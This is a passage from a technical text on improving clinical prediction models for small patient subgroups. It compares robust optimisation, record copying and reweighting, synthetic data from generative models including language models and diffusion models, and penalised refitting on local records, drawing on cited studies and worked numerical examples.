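A group's loss depends on how common the condition is in that group, as well as on how well the model works for it. Suppose the model gives everyone the average risk of their age group, which is 10% for people over 70 and 1.6% for younger people. The log loss, the usual training loss for risk models, is then 0.33 for the older group and 0.08 for the younger one. With a step size of 1 and equal starting weights, the older group's weight rises to 56% after one update and, if the losses stay the same, to 92% after ten. The older group gets this extra weight only because its outcomes are less predictable.

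Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, included one version of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that subtracts the part of the loss due to prevalence and another that updates the weights using each group's AUC instead of its loss. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* describes adding the whole cohort as an extra group so that overall performance can't fall too far.

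Pfohl and colleagues used hospital records to compare these methods with ordinary training. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions among 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths in two intensive-care databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They defined subgroups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. Besides five versions of DRO, they tried training a separate model for each subgroup, sampling every subgroup equally often, and choosing the model that performed best in its worst subgroup.

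None of the methods consistently beat a single model trained in the ordinary way on everyone. For deaths at Stanford, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.83 overall but only 0.73 among patients aged 75–90, and DRO did not raise it. DRO did reduce that group's calibration error by 0.4 percentage points, from 0.7, but it made calibration and AUC worse for some younger age groups. Sampling the groups equally improved calibration for Black patients, and separate models improved it for the two youngest age groups, again by less than half a percentage point. For readmissions and deaths in intensive care, ordinary training was as good as or better than every alternative.

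The researchers used flexible models and large datasets, and they warn that benefits might appear with simpler models, smaller cohorts or more extreme imbalance. The clinic is closer to those conditions, since the screening tool's training data included 500 older people, while the smallest racial group at Stanford had 8,189 patients.

Other comparisons also favour ordinary training. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* compares a model designed around subgroups with an unweighted model fitted to all patients. The unweighted model had a slightly higher AUC whether the subgroups were defined by age (0.886 against 0.885), sex (0.887 against 0.886) or race (0.887 against 0.881). Stronger ordinary models didn't close the gap between groups either. In tests by Kim and colleagues on data from three US states, accuracy in the worst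 group was 64% for a small neural network, 66% for XGBoost and 67% for a tabular foundation model, while average accuracy was 78–80%.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a subgroup may require more records from it, or features that make the outcome more predictable. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes a model that did worst on patients with both anaemia and a non-specific lung disease. Adding such patients from other hospitals to its training data raised its AUC in the subgroup and overall. With 2,000 training records from the subgroup, the model performed about as well there as in many other subgroups.

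### Copying a subgroup's cases

Copying a record has the same effect as raising its weight. Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, copy only records that belong to a chosen subgroup and have the rarer outcome, such as Black patients who died in hospital. They create up to 19 enriched datasets, each with one more copy of these records than the last, and train a model on each one and on the original data. They recalibrate each model by isotonic regression on validation patients and choose its threshold. They keep the three models with the highest balanced accuracy, pick the one that performs best in the subgroup, and use it only for that subgroup.

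They tested the method on predicting deaths in intensive care and deaths within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. Sensitivity rose in most subgroups where the original model had done badly.

| Outcome and subgroup | Sensitivity, original model | Sensitivity, after copying cases |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, patients aged 90 and over | 51% | 66% |
| Death after breast cancer, Asian patients | 62% | 78% |
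| Death after breast cancer, patients aged 40–49 | 58% | 75% |

Raising the weights of the same records instead of copying them gave similar results. A model trained on the subgroup alone did worse than the original on almost every measure, so a clinic that had to rely on 500 older records could have the same problem.

These gains don't show that the models rank patients better. Copying only the cases raises the apparent prevalence in the subgroup. If the screening tool's developers copied their 50 older cases 19 times, they would have 1,000 older cases and 450 older non-cases, a prevalence of 69%. The model would predict higher risks for older people, and more of them would score above the threshold whether or not they had the disease. Recalibrating on all groups together doesn't undo this.

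Two of the results fit this explanation. When the researchers raised the weights of all cases in every group equally, sensitivity hardly changed for Asian patients and for those aged 40–49, as we would expect if choosing the threshold afterwards cancelled the general rise in predicted risk. In the breast cancer model built for Asian patients, two indicators of race were among the six most important features, so the model had probably raised the predicted risk for the whole group. For patients under 30, balanced accuracy fell because the model produced too many false alarms.

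A lower threshold for the subgroup might therefore achieve much of the same gain. Afrose and colleagues found that separate thresholds worked poorly in small groups, probably because the groups had too few validation patients to choose the thresholds well. But choosing among 20 models also relies on those patients, so a developer who copies cases should check the AUC within the subgroup on new patients before concluding that copying improved the ranking.

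### Weighting toward a published average

Developers can also construct weights from summary statistics when they have no records from the target. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* applies this to patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The researchers had ten cohorts of 70 to 1,058 patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. Half the cohorts had surgery alone, and half had surgery and chemotherapy. The researchers trained models on one cohort to predict recurrence within five years and tested them on the other cohorts that had received the same treatment.

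The researchers reweighted the training data to match the average patient population described in a published meta-analysis. They fitted an initial model and sorted the training patients into eight bands of predicted risk. They then used the meta-analysis's mean and standard deviation of recurrence to calculate the share of patients expected in each band. Each band's weight was its expected share divided by its share of the training cohort, so a band with 30% of the training patients and an expected share of 15% would get a weight of 0.5. Finally, they refitted the model with these weights.

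Weighting improved average calibration in the other hospitals for three of the five surgery-only training cohorts and four of the five chemotherapy cohorts. The reduction in calibration error ranged from about 5% to more than 50%, and was largest where the unweighted model had been worst. The C-index hardly changed. The researchers call these "concept weights", but each patient's weight depends only on the risk predicted from their features, so the weights can change the mix of patients but not the risk of patients with given features. Multiplying them by a second set of weights based directly on the features tended to give worse results, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent reporting in the meta-analysis.

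Because only calibration improved, a clinic with labelled patients could correct the same error more directly by recalibrating. A clinic without them could look for a published model from a similar population. One model was trained at Johns Hopkins on surgery-only patients, most of whom had a recurrence. Its average calibration error was below 10 percentage points in two other high-risk cohorts but nearly 35 points in a low-risk cohort in Graz. In each of the five surgery-only cohorts, the model from the hospital with the most similar recurrence rate had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error. Good calibration didn't guarantee a useful model. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, but it gave almost every patient there a risk between 20% and 45%, and basing treatment decisions on it was hardly better than treating everyone.

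## Training on records drawn from a generative model of the subgroup

Weighting and copying can only reuse the 500 source records of people over 70, of whom 50 have the disease. In conditional resampling, developers fit a generative model of how all the features and outcomes occur together, then draw as many artificial older patients from it as they want. The method has the same aim as weighting, but its success also depends on how closely the artificial patients resemble real ones.

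### The procedure

Let A stand for the attributes that define the subgroup, such as age, and X for the remaining features. The developers

1. set aside some real records and fit a generative model of A, X and Y to the rest;
2. fix A at the subgroup's value, or draw it from the target's known mix, such as the ages on the clinic's patient list;
3. draw an outcome and the other features for each artificial patient, given A;
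4. train the classifier on the artificial records, either alone or together with the real ones;
5. compare the prevalence among the artificial records with the clinic's, and check the classifier's calibration on real patients.

If the clinic's patients are typical of over-70s in the source population, the developers can draw the outcomes from the model. If 15% of the clinic's patients have the disease instead of 10%, the developers can make 15% of the artificial patients cases and then draw features given age and outcome. This assumes group-label shift, meaning that features have the same distribution in the clinic as in the source population among patients of the same age and outcome. The assumption can fail if, for example, the clinic measures a marker on a different machine, because the artificial patients will still have readings from the old one.

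Prevalence in the artificial records needs checking because developers often draw equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and a generator can also produce too many or too few cases. The odds correction for prevalence fixes either problem once developers have counted the artificial cases.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) is an older variant that doesn't estimate a distribution. It takes a real record from the small group, picks one of its nearest neighbours in that group, and creates a new record at a random point between them:

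new record = record + u × (neighbour − record), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

If two older cases have marker values of 16 and 20 and u is 0.25, the new case has a value of 17. Every other feature also moves a quarter of the way from the first case to the second. ADASYN works the same way but creates more new records where the classes are hard to separate.

### Four kinds of generator

A Gaussian mixture describes the records as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, each with its own means, variances and correlations. Within one cluster, the features x of a person with attributes a follow a normal distribution with

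mean = μₓ + Σₓₐ Σₐₐ⁻¹ (a − μₐ)

variance = Σₓₓ − Σₓₐ Σₐₐ⁻¹ Σₐₓ

where μ stands for the cluster's means and Σ for the blocks of its covariance matrix. With one attribute and one feature, these become

mean = mₓ + r × (sₓ / sₐ) × (a − mₐ)

variance = sₓ² × (1 − r²)

where m is a mean, s a standard deviation and r the correlation. To draw a record, the developers first pick a cluster, with a probability proportional to the cluster's share of the data times its density at a, and then draw from the normal distribution above. Fitting separate mixtures to cases and non-cases lets them set the prevalence themselves.

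Sequential trees build a record one column at a time:

P(A, Y, X₁, X₂) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(X₁ | A, Y) × P(X₂ | A, Y, X₁)

A decision tree estimates each factor after the first. In the simplest version, the tree sorts the source records into small groups with similar values in the earlier columns, and the developers draw a value from the matching group. If the attributes come first in the order, the developers can easily fix them, because the trees for the other columns start from the chosen values.

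Diffusion models are the usual choice for images. Developers add random noise to real images in many small steps and train a neural network to remove it. They can then start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly to produce an image. The network also receives the patient's attributes and diagnosis, as labels or as a short text such as "80 year old female" followed by the findings, so developers can generate images of a particular kind of patient.

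A large language model can generate rows of a table without being fitted to the dataset. The developers describe the dataset in a prompt, include some real records as examples, and ask for new ones. They can name the subgroup in the prompt or supply examples only from that subgroup.

### A marker that stops rising with age

Suppose the healthy people in a source dataset have a mean age of 50 with a standard deviation (SD) of 15, and a blood marker with a mean of 10 and an SD of 4. The correlation between age and marker is 0.5. The developers fit a single Gaussian cluster to these records and ask for healthy people aged 80. The formulas give

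mean marker = 10 + 0.5 × (4/15) × (80 − 50) = 14

SD = 4 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 3.5

Now suppose the marker actually stops rising at 65, when its mean is 12. Few people in the source data are much older than that, so they hardly affect the fitted line. Real healthy 80-year-olds still average 12, but the artificial ones average 14, so the classifier learns from healthy records whose marker values are too high.

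Suppose that 80-year-olds with the disease average 18 with the same SD, that the generator reproduces this mean and SD correctly, and that the clinic refers everyone with a risk of at least 10%. If 10% of patients have the disease, the cut-off lies halfway between the two means.

| | Trained on real 80-year-olds | Trained on artificial 80-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Marker value at the cut-off | 15 | 16 |
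| Sensitivity in real patients | 81% | 72% |
| Specificity in real patients | 81% | 88% |
| Risk reported for a marker value of 18 | 33% | 18% |

The classifier trained on artificial patients misses 28% of cases instead of 19%. Recalibrating it on real patients would fix this, because a classifier that uses a single marker still ranks people correctly. If it used several markers, it would also give this marker too little weight relative to the others, which recalibration can't correct.

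Other generators would make different mistakes. A tree that put everyone over 65 in one group would draw marker values averaging 12, which is correct in this example, but if the marker kept rising with age, its values for 80-year-olds would be too low. SMOTE would stay close to the few real 80-year-olds and reproduce whatever was unusual about them. Where records are scarce, the artificial patients depend mostly on the generator's assumptions.

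### What artificial records can add

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, point out that with a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding artificial records is equivalent to reweighting. Suppose the developers add 9,000 perfect artificial records of older people to the 10,000 source records, 500 of which are from older people. Older people then account for 9,500 of 19,000 records, and so for half the weight in the training loss. Giving each of the 500 real records a weight of 19 instead produces the same share and, on average, the same loss.

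In practice the developers fit the generator to the same 10,000 records, so it can't contain any information that those records lack. Training on artificial patients drawn from it is an indirect way of fitting a classifier to the original data. For example, if the marker has an SD of 3.5 among the 50 older cases, the standard error of their average is about 0.5, and the average in a generator fitted to those cases will typically be wrong by about that much. Drawing 5,000 artificial cases gives a precise estimate of the generator's average but doesn't reduce this error.

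Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, found this floor when they used generators to extend compute-intensive molecular simulations. Their estimates improved as they drew more artificial series, up to a limit set by the training data and the generator. Still, a generator trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation gave estimates about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation.

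Such gains come from the generator's assumptions, which smooth out chance variation where records are sparse. Suppose that fitting one line through cases of all ages cuts the standard error for older cases from 0.5 to 0.4. The line then gives a lower mean squared error only if its bias is below 0.3, because 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². In the worked example, the bias for healthy 80-year-olds was 2. Developers can often build the same assumption into the classifier itself, for instance by giving the marker one coefficient for all ages, so a generator helps a simple classifier less than a flexible one.

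Artificial records may also keep their influence in large neural networks, where weights on training records can lose theirs. New records near an original one still constrain the network's predictions around it.

The other source of gains is outside information. A generator pretrained on millions of images or documents may contain information about older patients that is missing from the source records. But its errors can also be larger, because it has not been fitted to this population.

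Two theoretical results compare the gains with the generator's error. Both measure that error by the total variation distance d, the largest gap between the probabilities that the real and artificial distributions assign to the same event. Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier for partly artificial, balanced data has an error rate at most 2 × artificial share × d higher than the best classifier for the real balanced population. In the worked example, d is 0.23 for the artificial healthy 80-year-olds. If such records made up a quarter of the training data and the rest matched the real population, the error rate could rise by up to 11 percentage points.

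Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, give a bound for classifiers trained on finite data. With n real records and k artificial records for each real one, its main terms are roughly

excess error ≲ [2k / (1 + k)] × d + 1 / √((1 + k) × n)

The first term reflects the error from the generator's mistakes, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. Adding 500 artificial records to 500 real ones lowers the second term from 0.045 to 0.032, so the sum of the two terms falls only if d is below about 0.013. These terms give an upper limit with the constants left out, and a classifier can improve even when that limit rises. It is more certain that the gain can't exceed the classifier's avoidable error. If the tool misclassifies 20% of older people and the best classifier of the same type misclassifies 18%, even perfect artificial records can't reduce the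 error by more than two percentage points.

### Generators fitted to the same data

Juwara, El-Hussuna and El Emam (2024), in *An evaluation of synthetic data augmentation for mitigating covariate bias*, tested sequential trees on data from which they had removed part of one group. They fitted boosted decision trees to the remaining data, generated artificial members of the depleted group, and added these to the data, a procedure they call synthetic minority augmentation. They then fitted a logistic regression. In simulations with 500 repetitions, they compared this procedure with leaving the data alone and with five other remedies, including copying the group's records and SMOTE.

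In the complete data, the odds ratio for group membership was 1.25 and the AUC was 0.72. The table shows the average results when the researchers removed records regardless of people's other characteristics.

| Share of the group removed | No remedy | Copied records | SMOTE | Sequential trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%: odds ratio | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 15%: AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
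| 50%: odds ratio | 1.49 | 1.45 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| 50%: AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 80%: odds ratio | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 80%: AUC | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The trees recovered the odds ratio almost exactly when up to half the group was missing, but had no clear advantage when 80% was missing. The result at 50% also depended on how records were removed. When the chance of removal depended on a second characteristic, the trees gave odds ratios of 1.29 and 1.39 in two versions of the test, compared with 1.31 and 1.43 for the untreated data.

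The AUC matters more than the odds ratio for a screening tool, and it barely changed. It also barely changed in the Canadian Community Health Survey, which has 63,522 respondents. With 80% of the group removed, the AUC for predicting cardiovascular health was 0.69 without a remedy and 0.70 with trees, with copying, or with discarding records from the larger group. Women made up 45% of the survey, so even removing 80% of them would leave more than 5,000, about ten times as many as the older people the clinic's developers have.

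Ma and colleagues obtained larger gains in a simulation built to favour balancing. They trained a logistic regression with 15 features on 5,000 people from group A (2,000 of them cases) and 4,000 from group B (1,000 of them cases), then tested it on equal numbers of cases and non-cases from each group. The averages over 200 runs were as follows.

| Training data | AUC | Accuracy | Gap in sensitivity between groups |
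|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.771 | 61.9% | 28 points |
| Balanced by weights | 0.792 | 73.5% | 24 points |
| Balanced by SMOTE | 0.813 | 75.6% | 21 points |
| Balanced by ADASYN | 0.816 | 75.8% | 21 points |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from balancing, whichever method the researchers used. Only a third of the training records were cases, compared with half of the test records, and the classifier used a fixed threshold of 50%, so a prevalence correction would probably have produced much of the same gain. SMOTE and ADASYN improved the AUC by 0.02 more than weighting did, probably because the simulated features included extreme values. Weighting magnifies the influence of such records, while interpolation pulls new records towards the middle of the group. All the features were also continuous, which suits SMOTE better than the categories found in many medical records.

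In other runs, the researchers cut the number of group B cases to as few as 30, or group B as a whole to 60 people. The results with SMOTE and ADASYN became unstable at these sizes, which are close to the clinic's 50 older cases.

Kua and Song ran a broader test on images, using four neural-network classifiers and six datasets, two of them medical. They trained four kinds of generator from scratch on only the classifier's own training set, and added between 0.2 and 8 artificial images per real one. Test accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the three better generators improved three of the classifiers, but the fourth and most accurate classifier gained almost nothing or got worse. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, three of the four classifiers mostly lost accuracy.

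The researchers also tried adding altered copies of real images, made by cropping, flipping, rotating and changing colours. With the same number of added images and training steps, these copies produced most of the largest gains. A developer can make them without training a generator, so a method that generates artificial images should outperform them before anyone adopts it.

Artificial records are also a poor replacement for real ones. In *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*, Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) present HealthGen, which generates intensive-care records for patients of a chosen ethnicity or insurance type. They trained a classifier on artificial records alone to predict five treatments and tested it on real patients. On all five tasks, HealthGen's records gave better predictions than those from three earlier generators,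 but worse predictions than real data. For mechanical ventilation, the AUC was 0.77 with HealthGen's records and 0.81 with real ones. For drugs that raise blood pressure, it was 0.72 and 0.80. They also report that adding artificial patients from small groups to the real data improved predictions for those groups.

### Language models as generators

In *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data*, Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues (2024) tested a generator with outside information, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, on tables of patient records. They took 1,000 White patients and 100 Asian, Black or Hispanic patients from a hospital database (MIMIC-IV) or the Framingham heart study. They gave the model 20 of the minority group's records and asked for more, then trained a logistic regression on the real and artificial records and measured its AUC in the minority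 group. They repeated each experiment 25 times.

The artificial records gave the highest AUC in 13 of 17 combinations of group and outcome. This count slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers compared the better of two prompts with the four alternatives. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Group and outcome | No adjustment | Weighting | SMOTE | GPT-4 Turbo, group named |
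|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: Asian, admission | 0.813 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| Hospital: Black, return within 3 days | 0.625 | 0.593 | 0.587 | 0.651 |
| Framingham: Hispanic, coronary disease | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.672 | 0.790 |
| Framingham: Black, cardiovascular disease | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.617 |

On the hospital data, weighting and SMOTE lowered the AUC in all nine comparisons, while the language model's records usually raised it slightly. The large gains and losses came from Framingham, where the test groups were small. Framingham has only 215 Hispanic participants, 7.9% of whom developed coronary disease, so setting aside 100 for training left about nine cases for each test. The 25 repetitions of the experiment reused the same people, so the average can still be far from the true value.

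Naming the group in the prompt made little difference. In seven of the 13 successes, the better prompt didn't mention race and used examples drawn from the whole dataset. The artificial Black patients in the hospital data were about as similar to real White patients as to real Black ones. Their blood pressures also clustered too closely around the average, and some of the correlations between past hospital stays and emergency visits were weak or missing. So the model probably helped by supplying generally plausible patients, without capturing what distinguishes the subgroup. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and newer models might be better at generating patients from a named group.

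### Diffusion models for medical images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models in three areas of medicine. They trained these models on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones. They then generated artificial images, with equal numbers from each sex or other group and each diagnosis as common as in the original data, and trained a classifier on the real and artificial images together.

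- For slides of lymph nodes, the generator used 1.8 million unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, the best version was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than a classifier trained on unaltered real images. Its advantage over a classifier trained on real images with random colour changes was only 3.2%.
- For chest X-rays, the researchers trained the models on 201,055 images from one American dataset and tested them on another. The average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the difference in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. The generator used no images from the second dataset.
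- For skin conditions, the researchers limited one sex to 100 training images. Artificial images raised sensitivity for three high-risk cancers by 27.3% (again relative) in the original American population and by 63.5% in an Australian one.

The skin result is the most relevant to a small subgroup, but the generator was trained partly on unlabelled images from the Australian population, an advantage that weighting didn't have. A clinic could supply unlabelled images in the same way, so the result supports using them, but it is weaker evidence for a generator trained on source records alone. Most people in the Australian test data were also of the sex that was rare in the training data, so the gain in that group had a large effect on the overall result.

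Later studies examined how to combine artificial and real images. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to 68,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, each with a report and the patient's age, sex and race. They requested equal numbers of men and women and of four racial groups, and obtained 565,154 artificial X-rays. The table shows the average AUC for detecting several conditions.

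| Test data | 66,000 real images | Real and artificial mixed | Artificial first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (US) | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (US) | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing the two kinds of image helped at three of the four outside sites but not at the original hospital. Training on the artificial images first and then continuing on real ones worked best everywhere, although on CheXpert it was only negligibly better than mixing. The last stage uses only real images, so it can correct some of the generator's errors. Differences between groups in missed diagnoses also fell by 19.3%.

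The researchers used automatic classifiers to check that each image matched the requested age, sex and race, and regenerated any that failed. They gave up on 9.4% of requests, almost always because the images failed the race check, which left 97,903 images of Asian patients and about 156,000 of each other group. This filter removes obvious mistakes, but it may also discard realistic images of atypical patients. The artificial images of Asian patients are still based on 2,452 real ones and on what the generator learned from other groups and from its general pretraining.

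Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, ran a similar comparison with a classifier that detects COVID-19 on chest CT scans. They generated 40,000 artificial slices (single cross-sections of a scan), with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age band (five in total) and COVID-19 status. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

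| Training data | Average MCC across ten age-sex groups | MCC in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 artificial, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real and 40,000 artificial, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 artificial first, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Adding artificial slices to the large real dataset improved results. The researchers say that adding them to the set of 500 made results worse, but they never trained a classifier on 500 real slices alone. The comparison shows only that training on 500 real slices plus the artificial ones gave worse results than training on 58,499 real ones. The difference between the last two rows is more useful because those classifiers had nearly the same data. The order of training mattered far more than the 85 extra slices.

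The claim that 585 real slices can replace 58,499 needs more caution. The researchers fitted the generator to another 62,829 real slices from 644 patients, more than the 588 in the full training set, so a clinic with only 585 labelled slices could not have built it. They also appear to have tested the classifiers on some or all of those 644 patients, so the artificial images may have carried information about the test set.

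The generator also matched requested ages poorly. A separate classifier trained to recognise five age bands assigned only 33–37% of artificial images to the requested band, compared with 20% by chance. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors, because age is hard to judge from a CT slice. But if images requested for people over 80 often look like those of 60-year-olds, they will do little to help adapt a screening tool for a geriatric clinic.

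Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, without fitting it first. Classifiers trained only on its chest X-rays detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.88 on one set of real images and 0.79 on another, compared with 0.91 and 0.85 after training on the same number of real X-rays. These differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers had to crop the generated images first to remove watermarks and narrow the field of view. Without cropping, the AUC on the second set was 0.64.

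One experiment added artificial ultrasound images of the neck arteries to a real dataset with few people under 45 or over 59. The AUC rose from 0.748 to 0.777 for the younger group and from 0.790 to 0.814 for the older group, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably. The classifier predicted each person's age group, so the experiment doesn't show that artificial images of older people improve the detection of disease in them.

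### Checking the generator and choosing how much to draw

Comparing artificial records with real ones from the same subgroup can reveal an error like the one in the worked example. With 100 real healthy records from people around 80, the standard error of the average marker value is 0.35, so a difference of 2 would be obvious. Errors among cases are harder to detect, since with 50 older cases even a difference of 1 is only just larger than chance would explain. The comparison should cover correlations and spread as well as averages, because the patients generated by the language model had plausible average blood pressures but too little variation.

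Kua and Song suggest a test that doesn't require choosing which features to compare. They run a classifier on real and artificial records and take the difference between its error rates on the two. This difference can't exceed d for any classifier, so d is at least the largest difference found across several classifiers. If one misclassifies 20% of real older people and 8% of artificial ones, d is at least 0.12. A small difference is less informative because the classifiers may not use the features that the generator got wrong. In five of the six datasets, generators that did worse on this test tended to improve accuracy less.

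Developers can choose the number of artificial records by cross-validation. Ma and colleagues propose a search that starts with no artificial records and tries adding or removing them for one combination of group and outcome at a time. It tests each change on real validation records and keeps the change that most reduces the gap in sensitivity between groups, as long as overall accuracy falls by no more than a set amount, such as one percentage point. The search refits the generator in every fold so that validation records don't influence the artificial ones.

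In the simulation above, this search with SMOTE left a gap of 14 points, compared with 21 under full balancing, and the AUC rose slightly. In the COMPAS criminal justice data, the search also reduced the gap in sensitivity between men and women more than full balancing did, and full balancing sometimes gave less accurate predictions than leaving the data alone. But a clinic's developers would have about 17 older cases in each of three folds, too few to distinguish most settings reliably.

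Calibration also needs to be checked on real patients, since artificial ones would share the errors in the classifier's training data. Peng and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on artificial images were better calibrated than those trained on real images for pneumonia and kidney stones. In other tasks, the classifiers trained on artificial images tended to overestimate risk, even where the AUCs were similar. Correcting the intercept on labelled real patients can remove an overall overestimate.

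## Refitting with subgroup records

Running the reference test on more older patients adds information that artificial records can't. If the tool ranks older patients' risk poorly, recalibrating it on these results is not enough. It needs refitting, which means re-estimating the effects of its features and deciding how much weight to give a few local cases relative to many source records.

### Four models for the same records

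Let x be a person's features, and let A be 1 for people over 70 and 0 for everyone else. A logistic regression can use the older people's records in four ways.

pooled: log-odds = α + β·x + a·A

pooled with interactions: log-odds = α + β·x + A × (a + δ·x)

separate: log-odds = α₇₀ + β₇₀·x, fitted to older people only

adjusted source model: log-odds = L(x) + a + δ·x, fitted to older people only

The pooled model estimates one effect per feature for all ages, plus one number for being over 70. Interactions add δ, the amount by which each effect differs in older people. A separate model ignores the younger records. In the adjusted model, L(x) is the existing tool's log-odds, which stay fixed, and δ describes how older people depart from them. The developers choose a and δ to minimise

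loss on the older records + λ × (sum of the absolute values of δ)

The penalty sets small differences to exactly zero, so the model differs from the source only where the older records give clear evidence of a difference. To fit the model, a clinic needs only the tool's outputs and its own labelled patients.

Without a penalty, a model with an interaction between age group and every feature gives older people the same risks as a separate model. The adjusted model does too if λ is zero and the tool is a logistic regression on the same features. If λ is very large, only the intercept adjustment a remains, which is intercept recalibration. Values of λ in between give a result between recalibrating the tool and replacing it.

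### What 50 cases can estimate

Suppose the tool has 20 uncorrelated features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The effects of two features differ by 0.4 on the log-odds scale between older and younger people, and the other 18 have the same effect at all ages. At 10% prevalence, each coefficient in a separate model for older people has a standard error of about 1/√(0.9c), where c is the number of older cases. With 50 cases, that is 0.15. The errors in the 20 coefficients and the intercept combine, so a typical patient's log-odds are wrong by about √(21/45) = 0.68. That roughly doubles or halves the odds, so a patient with a true risk of 10% might get an estimate of 5% or 18%.

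The table shows the average squared error in older people's log-odds for three of the models, with the 150 younger cases from the running example.

| Older cases | Pooled | Pooled, with the two right interactions | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 50 cases, the separate model is the worst choice because its chance error alone, with no bias, is larger than the total error of the other models. It matches the pooled model at about 200 cases. The pooled model's bias also shrinks as older cases accumulate, because they make up a larger share of the data.

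The middle column applies when the developers already know which two effects change with age. If they had to find out from 50 older cases, a significance test would detect each real difference about two times in three, and would also flag about one of the 18 unchanged features by chance. Choosing a few interactions on medical grounds is safer than searching for them in the data. The penalised adjustment also searches the data, but with a less abrupt cutoff, so its error should usually fall between the middle column and the others.

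### Mixing source and local records in simulations

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated 2,592 combinations of shift, sample size and model, with 200 runs of each. The outcome's prevalence was about 10% in the target population. The source population could differ in patient mix, prevalence (about 20%), the effects of some predictors, or several of these. Target records made up a quarter, a half or three quarters of the data. The total sample size was one, two or four times the minimum that a standard formula requires.

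One study compared a logistic regression fitted only to target records with three methods that also used source records. The first method recalibrated the intercept of a source or pooled model on the target records, and the second recalibrated both the intercept and the slope. The third fitted one model to all the records, with more weight on source records that resembled target records and a separate intercept for the target.

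Source records helped most when data were scarce. With no shift and the smallest samples, every method that used source records had an AUC 0.03–0.04 higher than the target-only model. At four times that size, the gain was under 0.01. The methods that used source records hardly differed in AUC, so the choice between them depends on calibration. The next table gives their calibration slopes (ideally 1) when all three kinds of shift were present and a quarter of the records came from the target.

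| Method | Median slope | Middle 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target records only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| Pooled model, intercept recalibrated | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Pooled model, intercept and slope recalibrated | 0.95 | 0.72–1.24 |
| Weighted model | 0.81 | 0.69–0.93 |

The researchers recommend weighting, a method they had developed earlier, because its results were consistent across scenarios. In this scenario, though, its predictions were consistently too extreme. Recalibrating the intercept and slope was right on average but varied more, which matters because a clinic has only one sample to refit with. When bias and variation are combined, the typical error in the slope is about 0.14 for recalibration and 0.20 for weighting, so recalibration was still more accurate.

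The ranking of the methods changed under other conditions. When predictors had the same effects in both populations, correcting only the intercept performed as well as any other method and was more stable than also correcting the slope. When one effect was stronger in the source, the intercept-only model's median calibration slope fell to 0.75–0.81, and even the target-only model was better calibrated. When one predictor's average differed by four standard deviations between the populations, the weighted model gave every source record a weight of zero. This made it a target-only model, and its AUC was lower than those of the recalibrated models.

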